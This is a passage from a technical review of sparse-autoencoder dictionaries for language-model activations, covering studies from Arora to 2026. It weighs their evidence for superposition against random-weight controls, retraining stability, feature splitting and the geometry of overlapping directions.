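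The senses of real words are unknown, so they searched for about 2,000 directions in a 300-dimensional space such that each word's vector was close to a sum of at most five of them. The five directions for "tie" lay near words about clothing, league seasons, drawn matches, electrical wiring and opera singers. The opera singers are a mistake, and the method often got the last direction or two wrong. The method did about as well as non-native English speakers at picking a word's true senses from 20 candidates.

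Arora and colleagues stopped at 2,000 directions because the set hardly grew when they repeated the search from different random starting points, merged the results and removed duplicates. That makes the figure, almost seven directions per dimension, better supported than one chosen in advance. But a word vector is an average over every use of the word, and no later layer has to use it to determine the word's sense in a particular sentence. The result therefore shows that a sum of a few directions can describe such vectors, but it doesn't show that a language model stores and retrieves features this way while it processes text.

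### The first comparisons with neurons

In 2023, two groups published dictionaries for transformers within a few weeks of each other. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) trained theirs on the residual streams of two Pythia models, with widths of 512 and 1,024. They scored GPT-4's descriptions of the latents with the method OpenAI had used to score GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 XL's neurons.

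They compared the scores of 150 latents in each layer with those of the stream's own coordinates, random directions, principal components and independent components. Principal components are directions at right angles along which the activations vary most, and independent components are directions along which they vary as independently as possible. The latents scored far higher than all of these in the early layers. By layer 4, the independent components scored about as well, and in the final layer the latents had almost no advantage. This may be partly because units in later layers are easier to describe by their effect on the output, which GPT-4 was not given.

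The scores were also modest in absolute terms. The first five latents in the layer 1 dictionary, which is arbitrarily ordered, scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The result for independent components matters more for superposition. Because there can never be more independent components than dimensions, it shows that interpretable directions can exist without superposition.

Bricken and colleagues studied the 512 neurons of a one-layer transformer. They trained dictionaries with between 512 and 131,072 latents and examined one with 4,096 most closely. One of the researchers rated neurons and latents without knowing which was which, on a scale up to 14. The rating combined confidence in an interpretation, its specificity, and its fit with both the text that activated the unit and the tokens the unit made more likely. The passages came evenly from the whole range of activations, unlike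 those in earlier studies that used only the strongest activations.

The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not guess what it represented, while the median latent scored 12. Latents also scored higher in automated ratings, in which a language model read a description of a latent or neuron and predicted which tokens it promoted. The model was 74% accurate for latents and 58% accurate for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

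These results are good evidence that latents were easier to interpret than neurons in this model. But the human evidence is limited, because a single rater, who had helped write the paper, scored only 412 ranges of activation from 162 neurons and latents. Sampling evenly across activation levels also lowers the scores of neurons with one strong function and assorted weak activations, a kind that Cammarata has since reported in much larger models. And a layer of 512 neurons that does all of a model's nonlinear work probably represents unusually many features per neuron.

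A score of 0 doesn't show superposition either. Bricken and colleagues tried to remove superposition by training models with only one neuron active at a time, but the neurons were still polysemantic. To explain why, they consider a single neuron that is either on or off and four equally common features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron responds only to the first feature, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise has to guess among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron responds to two of the features, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, although nothing can recover the individual features from it.

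Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens on which one latent was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. No single neuron was as specific to Arabic. The neuron whose activations best matched the latent's responded to a mixture of non-English languages, and the latent's direction had sizeable weights on 27 neurons. In a replication on a similar model, published as a comment on the paper, Neel Nanda found that 92% of latents had directions spread over more than ten neurons. These results establish fairly well that small models use distributed representations, which examining single neurons could not do.

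### Dictionaries for large models

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) published the first study of a production model, *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They trained three dictionaries on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized model at the time. In each, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

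| Latents | Share never active | Latents in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | about 12 million |

The middle column shows why a dictionary's nominal size is a poor count of its working latents. Latents often stop responding to any input during training, and researchers call these latents dead. Bricken and colleagues had tried to revive them by periodically pointing them at inputs that the dictionary reconstructed badly. Gao and colleagues greatly reduced the problem, and only 7% of the 16 million latents in their GPT-4 dictionary were dead. But the label also depends on how much text the researcher checks. Templeton and colleagues called a latent dead if it was inactive on 10 million tokens. A working latent for something that occurs once in a billion tokens would have only about a 1% chance of being active in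 such a sample.

Latents that are active can be redundant too. In Nanda's replication, more than half of the latents were active on fewer than one token in 10,000, and almost all of these detected the same direction, which he could not interpret. Bricken and colleagues also had a group of latents that were very rarely active, which they left out of their ratings as a probable artefact of training. After they removed these and the dead latents, 3,636 of the 4,096 remained, or about seven per neuron.

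Larger dictionaries had latents for rarer concepts. Templeton and colleagues looked for latents for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and compared the results with how often each name occurred in text. A dictionary with n latents in use had about an even chance of including a concept that occurred slightly less than once in n tokens. The pattern was similar in all four categories and all three dictionaries, so dictionary size largely determined which concepts were included. There was no sign that even the largest dictionary included every concept the model represented.

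They also compared latents with neurons. In a random sample of latents, 82% had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer. In a comparison of 100 random latents with 100 random neurons, the latents were again easier to describe.

Gemma Scope publicly released such dictionaries for every layer of the open models Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and much of the later research uses them. Typical dictionaries for the 2B model have 16,000 or 65,000 latents, while its residual stream has 2,304 dimensions.

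### Turning latents up and down

Readable latents might only describe patterns in the text that are reflected in the activations but don't affect the model's output. Researchers check this by changing a latent's activation and running the rest of the model. The autoencoder isn't trained on the model's output, so if a latent that is active on Arabic text also makes Arabic characters more likely, the match is not a result of how the autoencoder was trained.

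The most natural test is ablation, which subtracts the latent's contribution, f_i d_i, from the activation vector. The one-layer model predicted Arabic characters less well without the Arabic latent. Cunningham and colleagues found a latent for certain apostrophes, and removing it mainly lowered the model's score for a following "s", as in "let's".

Templeton and colleagues ablated every active latent while Claude 3 Sonnet completed a sentence about how John feels after saying he wants to be alone. The two latents with the largest effects in favour of "sad" over "happy" were one for wanting to be alone and one for sadness. Several of the most strongly active latents had smaller effects, including one for the word "be" in phrases such as "want to be".

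Cunningham and colleagues also gave a Pythia model a sentence in which Alice hands a snack to Bob, and replaced some latents' activations with those from a version about Vanessa. To move the model's prediction a given distance towards "Vanessa", they had to replace fewer latents than principal components. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty had no such advantage, so the benefit came from sparsity and not just from having more directions.

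When Templeton and colleagues set a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its highest natural value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Setting a latent for code errors to three times its maximum made the model invent an error message for a correct program. When they set the same latent to a large negative value and gave the model a faulty program, it gave the output the program would have produced without the bug. When they turned up a latent for functions that add, the model answered 3 for a function that multiplies 1 by 2.

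These results show that later layers respond to the direction as the description predicts. They are weaker evidence of how the model normally uses the direction, because the model never produces negative latent activations or activations ten times their natural maximum. The examples were also chosen for their clear meanings. The ablations avoid these unnatural activation values, and Bricken and colleagues' test of which tokens a latent promotes covered latents in general rather than selected examples.

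### Latents and neurons in 2025 and 2026

The ratings from 2023 and 2024 mostly asked whether someone could describe a unit. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, instead applied their distribution-based score, which needs no description. It uses a measure called the Jensen–Shannon distance, and is 0 if a unit's activations have the same distribution for every concept and 1 if the distributions don't overlap. They averaged it over all the units. For Gemma 2 2B, they compared the model's own "neurons" with two Gemma Scope dictionaries:

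| Dataset | Number of concepts | Model's own units | 16,000 latents | 65,000 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 4 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| News topics | 4 | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Emotions | 6 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Encyclopedia categories | 14 | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Types of name | 7 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.62 |

Latents separated the concepts better than the model's own units on every dataset, and more so in the larger dictionary, but the separation was still far from perfect. Of the 80 latents with the highest average activation for each part of speech, 18% were shared by all four, compared with 38% for the model's own units.

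Fereidouni and colleagues also tried to erase a concept while leaving the others intact. Their own method reduces each activation according to how likely it is to have come from the target concept. Applied to latents, it lowered accuracy on a news topic by 60 percentage points more than on the other topics, compared with 35 points when applied to the model's own units. It worked better on latents in 38 of 40 comparisons, while setting the relevant latents or units to zero worked better on latents in only 19 of 40. Zeroing often damaged every concept about equally, which would not happen if each latent stood for just one concept.

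The comparison has a serious limitation. Fereidouni and colleagues use "neurons" to mean the coordinates of the residual stream, and nothing in a transformer encourages features to line up with those coordinates. They are therefore an easy baseline to beat, and a suitable rotation might have beaten them too. The score also favours sparse units, because a unit that is active for only one concept automatically gets 1, even if it is active on just a few texts.

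In the studies of probing, circuits and readability described earlier, dictionaries had little or no advantage over MLP neurons. The claim that latents are far easier to understand than neurons therefore looks weaker than it did in 2023, although readable neurons don't rule out superposition.

### From latents to features

Sparse dictionaries are evidence for superposition if they recover more separate features than the layer has dimensions. Bricken and colleagues found 3,636 latents in regular use in a layer of 512 neurons, and most of the latents they rated were interpretable and had sensible effects on the output. If just one in seven of the 3,636 is a separate feature, the layer has more features than neurons. The margin is much larger for Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic hasn't published the model's width, but if it were 10,000, one separate feature among every 1,200 latents in use would be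 enough.

This bar is low enough that the argument holds even if many latents are dead, duplicated or badly described, because thousands of good ones would remain. The argument is much less robust to an error that affects nearly all latents in the same way, and composition could be such an error.

The layer in the earlier example represents sixteen coloured shapes with eight features, four colours and four shapes, all at right angles. If one object appears at a time, with its colour and shape each at strength 1, a dictionary with eight latents reconstructs every object from two active latents, at a sparsity penalty of 2λ. A dictionary with sixteen latents can have one for "red triangle", whose direction lies halfway between "red" and "triangle". That latent alone reconstructs the object with an activation of √2, so the penalty is only 1.41λ. Both reconstructions are perfect, so training will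 favour the sixteen latents over the eight real features.

All sixteen latents would pass the tests described so far. For example, "red triangle" accurately describes when its latent is active. Subtracting that latent removes both the colour and the shape, and turning it up makes later layers respond as they would to a red triangle. A researcher would count sixteen readable and causally active latents in eight dimensions, even though the layer has no superposition.

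Results from real dictionaries are consistent with this worry. A single latent for San Francisco in Templeton and colleagues' smallest dictionary corresponds to two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. One of Bricken and colleagues' dictionaries has over a hundred latents that respond mainly to the word "the", each in a different context, such as mathematics or physics. The model might have a hundred features for "the", or it might have one for "the" and others for the contexts, in which case each latent combines two features, as in the red triangle example.

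Bricken and colleagues think that at least some of these latents are separate features, because such features would improve the model's predictions. If their one-layer model stored "the" and physics separately, its output would be roughly the sum of two effects, one favouring whatever follows "the" and the other favouring physics words. A dedicated feature could favour just the nouns that follow "the" in physics. But this argument only concerns what would help the model, and the sparsity penalty would produce such latents even if the model stored "the" and physics separately. A direct test would check whether the latent's effect on the output differs from the sum of the two simpler effects.

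Some new latents in a larger dictionary cover new subjects rather than splitting an old latent into finer versions. Templeton and colleagues found a group of latents about earthquakes in their two larger dictionaries, with nothing related nearby in the smallest. New subjects like this are better evidence of additional features than splits are, although a model might still represent earthquakes by combining more general properties.

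The argument also assumes that the latents reflect what the model has learned. Shi and colleagues note that sparse autoencoders can score well on some of the same evaluations even when their directions barely move from their random starting points. The ratings therefore need to be compared with those of suitable controls.

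## Testing dictionaries against random baselines and repeated training

A flexible enough method might produce readable latents from almost any activations, whether or not the model had learned anything. Researchers test for this with controls that change one part of the procedure at a time:

| What the researcher changes | Expected result if latents reflect learned features |
|---|---|
| Replaces the model's weights with random numbers | Latents become less readable or much simpler |
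| Stops part of the dictionary from learning | Scores fall |
| Trains the dictionary again from another random start | Most latents recur |
| Trains a larger dictionary | Most of the old latents remain |
| Uses artificial activations built from known features | Latents match the known features |

### Models with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained dictionaries on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on random versions of the same models. In one version, they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In another, they did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input. The third was the model before training. As a control where the method ought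 to fail, they also fed the trained model a new random vector for every token, so the same token had a different vector each time it appeared.

A language model described 100 latents from each dictionary. It was then shown passages with some tokens highlighted and used the description to judge whether those tokens activated the latent. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the scores for the noise input were close to chance. So the method finds readable latents even in models that have learned nothing, though not in the noise input. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones, which fits an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues, whose ratings clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

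The latents from the random models mostly detect single tokens. One is active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Another is active on "Christian", both in "Hans Christian Anderson" and in "Christian leaders". Such latents are easy to describe, and a judge can easily predict when they will be active.

Interpretable features exist in random models because the text already has a sparse structure, which random weights preserve. Even a random model gives each token its own embedding, and only one token is present at each position. If a vector x is a sum of a few directions, x = Dz, then multiplying it by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which is a sum of just as few directions with the same coefficients. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues found that random networks with nonlinear functions also kept this structure and perhaps sharpened it. They did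 not determine how much each effect matters in transformers.

This result also affects what counts as interesting evidence of superposition. The smallest Pythia model has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and a residual stream with 512 dimensions. Even if the embeddings are random, one can identify a token from its vector, so the stream has about 100 recoverable properties per dimension before any training. This is a trivial kind of superposition, and a dictionary full of single-token latents shows little more than that the vocabulary has more tokens than the stream has dimensions.

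One measure, token entropy, did separate the trained models from the random ones. For each latent, Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy of the tokens that activate it, −Σ p log p, where p is each token's share of the latent's total activation. The entropy is 0 for a latent that is active on only one token, and about 2.1 for one that is equally active on eight. It rose from layer to layer in the trained models but stayed low in the random ones. The latents for the noise input also had high entropy, but their descriptions were bad. Only the trained models had latents that were active on many different tokens and still matched their descriptions well.

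### Dictionaries that barely learn

A second control leaves the model unchanged and restricts the dictionary's training. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) froze either the encoder, which determines when latents are active, or the decoder, which holds their directions, at its random starting values. They also tried a "soft-frozen" decoder, in which each direction could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. The results below are for a dictionary of 73,728 latents in the middle of Gemma-2-2B, with about 160 active per token.

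| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing accuracy, best latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The editing test changes one fact about a thing while leaving others alone, for example by making the model place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French. Korznikov and colleagues also had a language model read a latent's description and judge which passages activate it. Its accuracy averaged 0.90 for the fully trained dictionary and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. They conclude that these scores are not enough to show that a dictionary has found meaningful features.

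That conclusion is right about the scores, but the restricted dictionaries are less random than they sound. A soft-frozen direction can consist of 0.8 times its starting direction plus 0.6 times any direction at right angles to it. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a similarity of about 0.02 with a given feature, but a soft-frozen direction can reach about 0.6. Raising the minimum similarity to the starting direction from 0.8 to 0.95 lowers that maximum to about 0.3. With the stricter limit, the dictionary explained 0.69 of the variance and scored 0.64 on probing and 0.68 on editing. These scores hold up surprisingly well, although training could still change the directions somewhat.

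Freezing the decoder is also a weak test of readability. A latent's description depends on when the latent is active, and the encoder can still learn that when the decoder is frozen. Freezing the encoder is the more relevant control, and in that case only about 30% of latents had descriptions that scored above 0.7. Readable latents therefore depend on training the dictionary, even if the model itself doesn't need to be trained.

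The editing scores are hard to interpret outside the layer in the table. In a later layer of Gemma and in Llama-3-8B, every dictionary, trained or not, scored between 0.48 and 0.53. The score averages how often the edit changes the target fact and how often it spares the others, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. The probing result is a more serious problem for dictionaries, because with more than 70,000 latents, a few will correlate with almost any concept by chance. Finding one latent that correlates with a concept is therefore weak evidence that the dictionary has isolated it.

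Explained variance was the only score that was consistently better with full training. The difference was statistically significant in all 30 comparisons for explained variance, but in only 21 for probing and 20 for editing. Each comparison used only three training runs.

### Training again from another random start

If latents correspond to real features, two dictionaries trained on the same activations should contain the same latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two dictionaries of 32,768 latents on the output of an MLP in the 160-million-parameter Pythia model. The two runs used the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. They matched the latents one to one, once by encoder weights and once by direction, and counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same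 partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

Only 42% of the latents were shared between two training runs. For a dictionary of 131,072 latents on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. After nine runs on the Pythia model, about 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary had no counterpart in the other eight. Some of these were readable. One latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases had a description score of 0.865, but its similarity to the latent paired with it in the second dictionary was just 0.10. Readability is therefore a poor guide to whether a latent will recur. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) similarly finds that good functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features.

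The 42% is also evidence that something in the activations leads both dictionaries to the same directions. Two random directions in this layer's 768-dimensional output rarely have a similarity above 0.15, so thousands of one-to-one matches above 0.7 cannot be a coincidence.

The share also depends on how one trains the dictionary. It fell when Paulo and Belrose used more latents or let more of them be active at once, and rose when they trained longer. Dictionaries trained with the older penalty on total activation were more stable than those that keep a fixed number of latents active per token. But Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the more stable dictionaries explained less of the variance at about the same sparsity (83%, compared with 89%).

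Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 latents each on GPT-2's residual stream to estimate how often each latent recurs. About 52% of latents were stable, recurring in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, recurring in at most 5%. Removing stable latents damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Unstable latents were active less often, and their descriptions more often referred to fragments of words. After longer training, on 10 billion tokens, about 8% of latents were still unstable.

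An unstable latent may still reflect real structure. If several features lie in one plane, a dictionary can describe points in that plane with many different sets of directions, and the random start determines which set it learns. Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data with 80 ordinary features and 20 features confined to a plane. Nearly all the ordinary features recurred across runs and matched the true directions, while those in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, the unstable latents from different runs occupied much the same region of the space, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

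They also repeated the random-weights control on a randomly initialised GPT-2, where many latents still had good descriptions but few were stable across training runs. Recurrence can therefore separate trained models from random ones even though the descriptions cannot. The contrast may be partly due to vocabulary size, though. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, so a dictionary of 16,384 latents cannot have one for each, and different runs on a random model may just produce latents for different tokens.

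### Splitting and absorption

Latents also change when the dictionary grows. In Claude 3 Sonnet, one San Francisco latent became eleven, an example of feature splitting. Suppose a model has three features at right angles, "fruit", "lemon" and "plum", and every lemon or plum also activates "fruit". A dictionary with two latents for these features can have one for "fruit + lemon" and one for "fruit + plum". It reconstructs each input perfectly from a single latent but has no latent for fruit in general. A larger dictionary has room for a separate latent for each of the three features.

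In absorption, the general latent survives but fails to activate on some inputs that it should cover. Paulo and Belrose describe the example of a latent for words that start with L alongside one for "lion". If the "lion" direction already includes the "starts with L" direction, the general latent can stay off on "lion", which saves one active latent. The description of the general latent will then be correct for almost all words but wrong for a few apparently arbitrary ones.

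Both effects can make a latent combine several of the model's features, but they don't necessarily make the dictionary overcount those features. A family with one general feature and n specific ones has n + 1 features, while a fully split dictionary has only n latents for it. The dictionary overcounts when it has a latent for each combination of properties, as with the four colours and four shapes that can produce sixteen latents from eight features. Splitting also makes latents overlap when the underlying features don't. The latents "fruit + lemon" and "fruit + plum" have a cosine similarity of 0.5, although the features for fruit, lemon and plum are at right angles to each other.

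### Artificial data with known features

Researchers can check a dictionary's directions only when they know the true features, so they also test dictionaries on artificial activations built from known features. Dictionaries recover these features well under easy conditions. When Heap and colleagues mixed 512 features into 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time, dictionaries with enough latents and a suitable sparsity penalty recovered the features almost perfectly.

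Korznikov and colleagues set a much harder test, with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions and an average of 20 active at once. They gave four dictionary designs the correct number of latents and sparsity. When all features were equally common, one design, which keeps exactly 20 latents per sample, recovered 99.9% of them. The other three still explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, with one finding 3 of the 3,200. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. The best recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, almost all of them the most common ones.

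The test may be harsher than the conditions in real models, because it has five dimensions per active feature, while the Gemma dictionaries have about 14 per active latent. But it shows that a dictionary can reconstruct most of the activation from directions that are nearly all wrong. This weakens explained variance as evidence, and explained variance was the only score that reliably separated trained dictionaries from restricted ones. The test also suggests that real dictionaries miss many rare features.

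### What dictionaries fail to reconstruct

Gao and colleagues found that the error, the part of the activation a dictionary leaves unexplained, seems to level off as dictionaries grow. If missing features were the only problem, it should shrink towards zero. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied this error in published dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They fitted a matrix to predict the error vector from the original activation. The prediction accounted for about half of the error, though the share ranged from 15% to 72% depending on the dictionary.

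In the middle layers of Gemma, for a fixed number of active latents, the predictable part of the error shrank as dictionaries grew, while the unpredictable part stayed about the same. Engels and colleagues trained new dictionaries on each part. Those trained on the unpredictable part had less accurate reconstructions and less readable latents than those trained on the predictable part. Yet both parts affected the model's predictions in proportion to their size. Larger dictionaries also mostly failed on the same tokens as smaller ones.

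The predictable part probably contains features that the dictionary hasn't learned yet, in which case there are more features than latents. Missed features in superposition would also contribute to the unpredictable part, because no linear map can fully separate two features stored as h = f1 − f2. But that contribution should fall as dictionaries learn more features, and the total unpredictable error didn't fall. The encoder isn't the main cause either, because replacing it with a better search for active latents reduced this error only slightly. Some of what the model represents may not be a sum of a few fixed directions. This means the standard picture of superposition is incomplete for these layers, but it doesn't invalidate the latents that dictionaries do find.

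### The theory of atomic features

Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a list of the features a model truly uses. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that the same instability should be expected even if a true list exists. They assume that each activation is a sum of at most K directions from a fixed set of "atoms". They prove that if every combination of K atoms occurs, with sufficiently varied strengths, this description is unique in the strong sense that any smaller dictionary that reconstructs every activation exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many directions at once.

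Their main result concerns dictionaries too small to hold every atom. With suitable sparsity, such a dictionary should recover the most common atoms, and a larger one should also recover some rarer ones. The guarantee is weak. If an atom's frequency is inversely proportional to the square of its rank, the number of atoms guaranteed to be recovered grows only with the square root of the dictionary's size. Dictionaries did much better than this in simulations.

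The theory predicts that many latents in a small dictionary will be present in all larger ones, that dictionaries trained on different text will share the atoms common in both sets of text, and that general latents lost to splitting will return once the dictionary is large enough. Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. The vectors had 3,072 dimensions in one model and 4,096 in the other, and the dictionaries had from 512 to 131,072 latents.

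About 70% of the directions in dictionaries of 4,096 latents had a match in every larger dictionary. Between dictionaries of 16,384 latents trained on different collections of text, 26–59% of directions matched. Principal components fitted to the same collections matched in at most 15% of cases, and usually in about 1%. For the third prediction, they looked at latents for words that begin with "a", and measured what share of words with a given two-letter beginning activated the general latent:

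| Latents in dictionary | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The general latent broke up in the medium dictionary and returned in the largest, as predicted. But the largest dictionary could also use more latents at once. When Peng and colleagues let the smaller dictionaries use as many, the dip disappeared, so splitting may come mainly from too strict a limit on active latents. They suspect that Anthropic's dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet were also too sparse, and that their neighbouring latents for the Golden Gate Bridge, Alcatraz and the Presidio each combine a shared San Francisco atom with a specific one.

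Paulo and Belrose disagree with Peng and colleagues more about what to measure than about the data. A larger dictionary can share more latents with a second run, but a smaller fraction of its total, because most of the latents it adds are for rare features that it recovers unreliably. Consistent with this, GPT-2's unstable latents were rarer on average, but Paulo and Belrose also found many unshared latents that were active more often than the shared ones.

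The tests have not yet covered the layers inside a text-generating model, where the disputed results come from. Principal components are an easy baseline to beat, and embedding models with random weights would be a harder one. The uniqueness theorem doesn't solve the problem of composition in general. Its assumptions fail in the coloured-shapes example because two colours never occur together and feature strengths never vary. Sixteen composite latents therefore describe the data more sparsely than the eight real features.

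### Which results survive

A count of latents, a high readability score or one latent that detects a concept is no longer enough by itself to show that a dictionary has found what a model learned. These tests do less to weaken evidence from changing a single latent. Random models cannot reproduce that evidence because their output is meaningless, and the editing test used many latents at once, chosen by further training. The finding that a latent active on Arabic text also promotes Arabic characters therefore still holds.

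The recurring latents are the best remaining evidence of superposition, because even the strict counts exceed the number of dimensions:

| Layer | Dimensions | Latents | Recurring latents | Per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, residual stream | 768 | 16,384 | about 8,600 (in at least 95% of other runs) | 11 |
| Pythia 160M, MLP output | 768 | 32,768 | about 13,800 (in a second run) | 18 |
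| Llama 3 8B, MLP output | 4,096 | 131,072 | about 39,000 (in a second run) | 10 |

For GPT-2, it would be enough if one in eleven stable latents were a separate feature and more than a token detector. Many of them seem to be more than token detectors, since about a third of their descriptions mention phrases, compared with 4% for unstable latents.

Directions that recur across training runs are not necessarily separate features. Every run on the coloured shapes could find the same sixteen composites, because the composites do not depend on the random initialization. The controls have largely ruled out that all these directions are accidents of training the dictionary, but thousands of them could still be combinations of a few hundred simpler ones.

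## Measuring overlap and interference between feature directions

The angles between a dictionary's feature directions can help distinguish superposition from composition, since only superposition should make unrelated features overlap. Researchers measure these angles, then change one feature and check whether this disturbs others.

### How much overlap to expect by chance

To measure overlap, researchers scale every direction to length 1 and take the dot product of each pair, which is the cosine of the angle between them. A cosine of 0.02 means little without a comparison with chance. In m dimensions, the mean squared cosine between random directions is 1/m, so in 4,096 dimensions the root-mean-square cosine is 1/64, or 0.0156.

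There is also a floor, called the Welch bound. For n directions in m dimensions, with n larger than m, the mean squared cosine between different directions is at least

(n − m) / (m(n − 1)).

The bound follows from the n × n matrix of all the cosines, including each direction's cosine of 1 with itself. The matrix has at most m nonzero eigenvalues, because the directions lie in m dimensions, and the eigenvalues add up to n, the sum of the diagonal. The squared entries add up to the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which has a minimum of n²/m when the m eigenvalues are equal. Subtracting n for the diagonal and dividing by the n(n − 1) other entries gives the bound.

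For 128,000 directions in 4,096 dimensions, the floor on the root-mean-square cosine is 0.0154. The best possible packing is therefore less than 2% better than random placement, so average overlap cannot tell the two apart. It cannot even show that the directions are different from one another:

| 128,000 directions in 4,096 dimensions | Distinct directions | Root-mean-square cosine | Pairs beyond ±0.1 |
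|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal packing, all pairs equally close | 128,000 | 0.0154 | 0 |
| Random | 128,000 | 0.0156 | about 1 |
| 4,000 directions at right angles, each copied 32 times | 4,000 | 0.0156 | about 2 million |

The last row has no superposition, but only the last column shows this. Composition can mislead in the same way. In the layer that represents four colours and four shapes with eight features, each of the sixteen composite latents has a cosine of 0.5 with the six that share its colour or shape and 0 with the other nine. Their root-mean-square cosine is 0.32, compared with 0.35 for random directions in eight dimensions, so the average alone makes them look like sixteen carefully packed features, which the individual cosines show they are not.

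Real dictionaries would not reproduce those zeros exactly. Suppose a model's features are all at right angles, but each latent has a cosine similarity of only 0.7 with the feature it matches, and the errors are random. In 4,096 dimensions, unrelated latents would then have a root-mean-square cosine of √((1 − 0.7⁴)/4096), or 0.0136, which is close to the chance level. Superposition predicts small overlaps between unrelated latents, but an imprecise dictionary produces them too.

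Interference depends on how many features are active at once as well as on how much their directions overlap, so even small cosines can add up to a harmful amount. If 100 of 128,000 random directions are active at strength 1, the interference in the reading of any other feature is typically about √100/64, or 0.16. A threshold of 0.5 would detect nearly all of the 100 active features, but would also falsely detect about 90 inactive ones. With 1,000 active features, the typical interference would be 0.49, and the threshold would be useless.

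### Overlap without interference

Two directions can also overlap a lot without interfering. For example, w1 = (1, 0) and w2 = (0.6, 0.8) have a cosine of 0.6. If a later layer reads the first feature with w1, the second feature adds a false signal of 0.6. If the layer reads with (1, −0.75) instead, it gets 1 from the first feature and 0 from the second. A later layer can do this for every feature if no direction is a linear combination of the others, which requires at least as many dimensions as features. So a high cosine alone is not evidence of superposition.

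Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, draw the same distinction in general terms. A feature is linearly represented if the model adds a direction to the activations in proportion to the feature's value, and linearly accessible if a dot product can recover that value. Elhage and colleagues had treated linear accessibility as a consequence of linear representation. The cosines between dictionary latents describe only how features are represented, while interference depends on how later layers read them.

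The cosine between two directions depends on the choice of inner product (a generalised dot product). If one stretches the vector space along one axis and adjusts the weights that read from it to compensate, the angles change but the readings don't. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) proposes that the meaningful inner product is one, estimated from the unembedding, that puts concepts at right angles if they can vary independently. Changing the inner product can only change which pairs seem to overlap. It can't make room for more than m directions at right angles, and the Welch bound holds for every inner product.

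### Related features

Directions for related concepts overlap far more than they would by chance. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, measured this for 32 scales such as beautiful–ugly and soft–hard. They computed the directions from the model's activations instead of taking them from a feature dictionary. For each scale, they used ten pairs of opposites. They averaged the activations on prompts about each word, subtracted one average from the other within each pair, and averaged the ten differences to get one direction. The activations came from halfway through the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and about a third of the way through the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2.

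In a survey, 1,750 Americans rated 360 words on the same scales. When people's ratings on two scales were similar, the corresponding directions had a high cosine similarity. The first three principal components of the 32 directions explained over 45% of their variance in the smaller model and over 33% in the larger, compared with about 9% for 32 orthogonal directions. If the directions have equal lengths, shares that large require a root-mean-square cosine between directions of at least 0.22 in the smaller model and 0.15 in the larger. The values expected by chance are 0.018 and 0.011.

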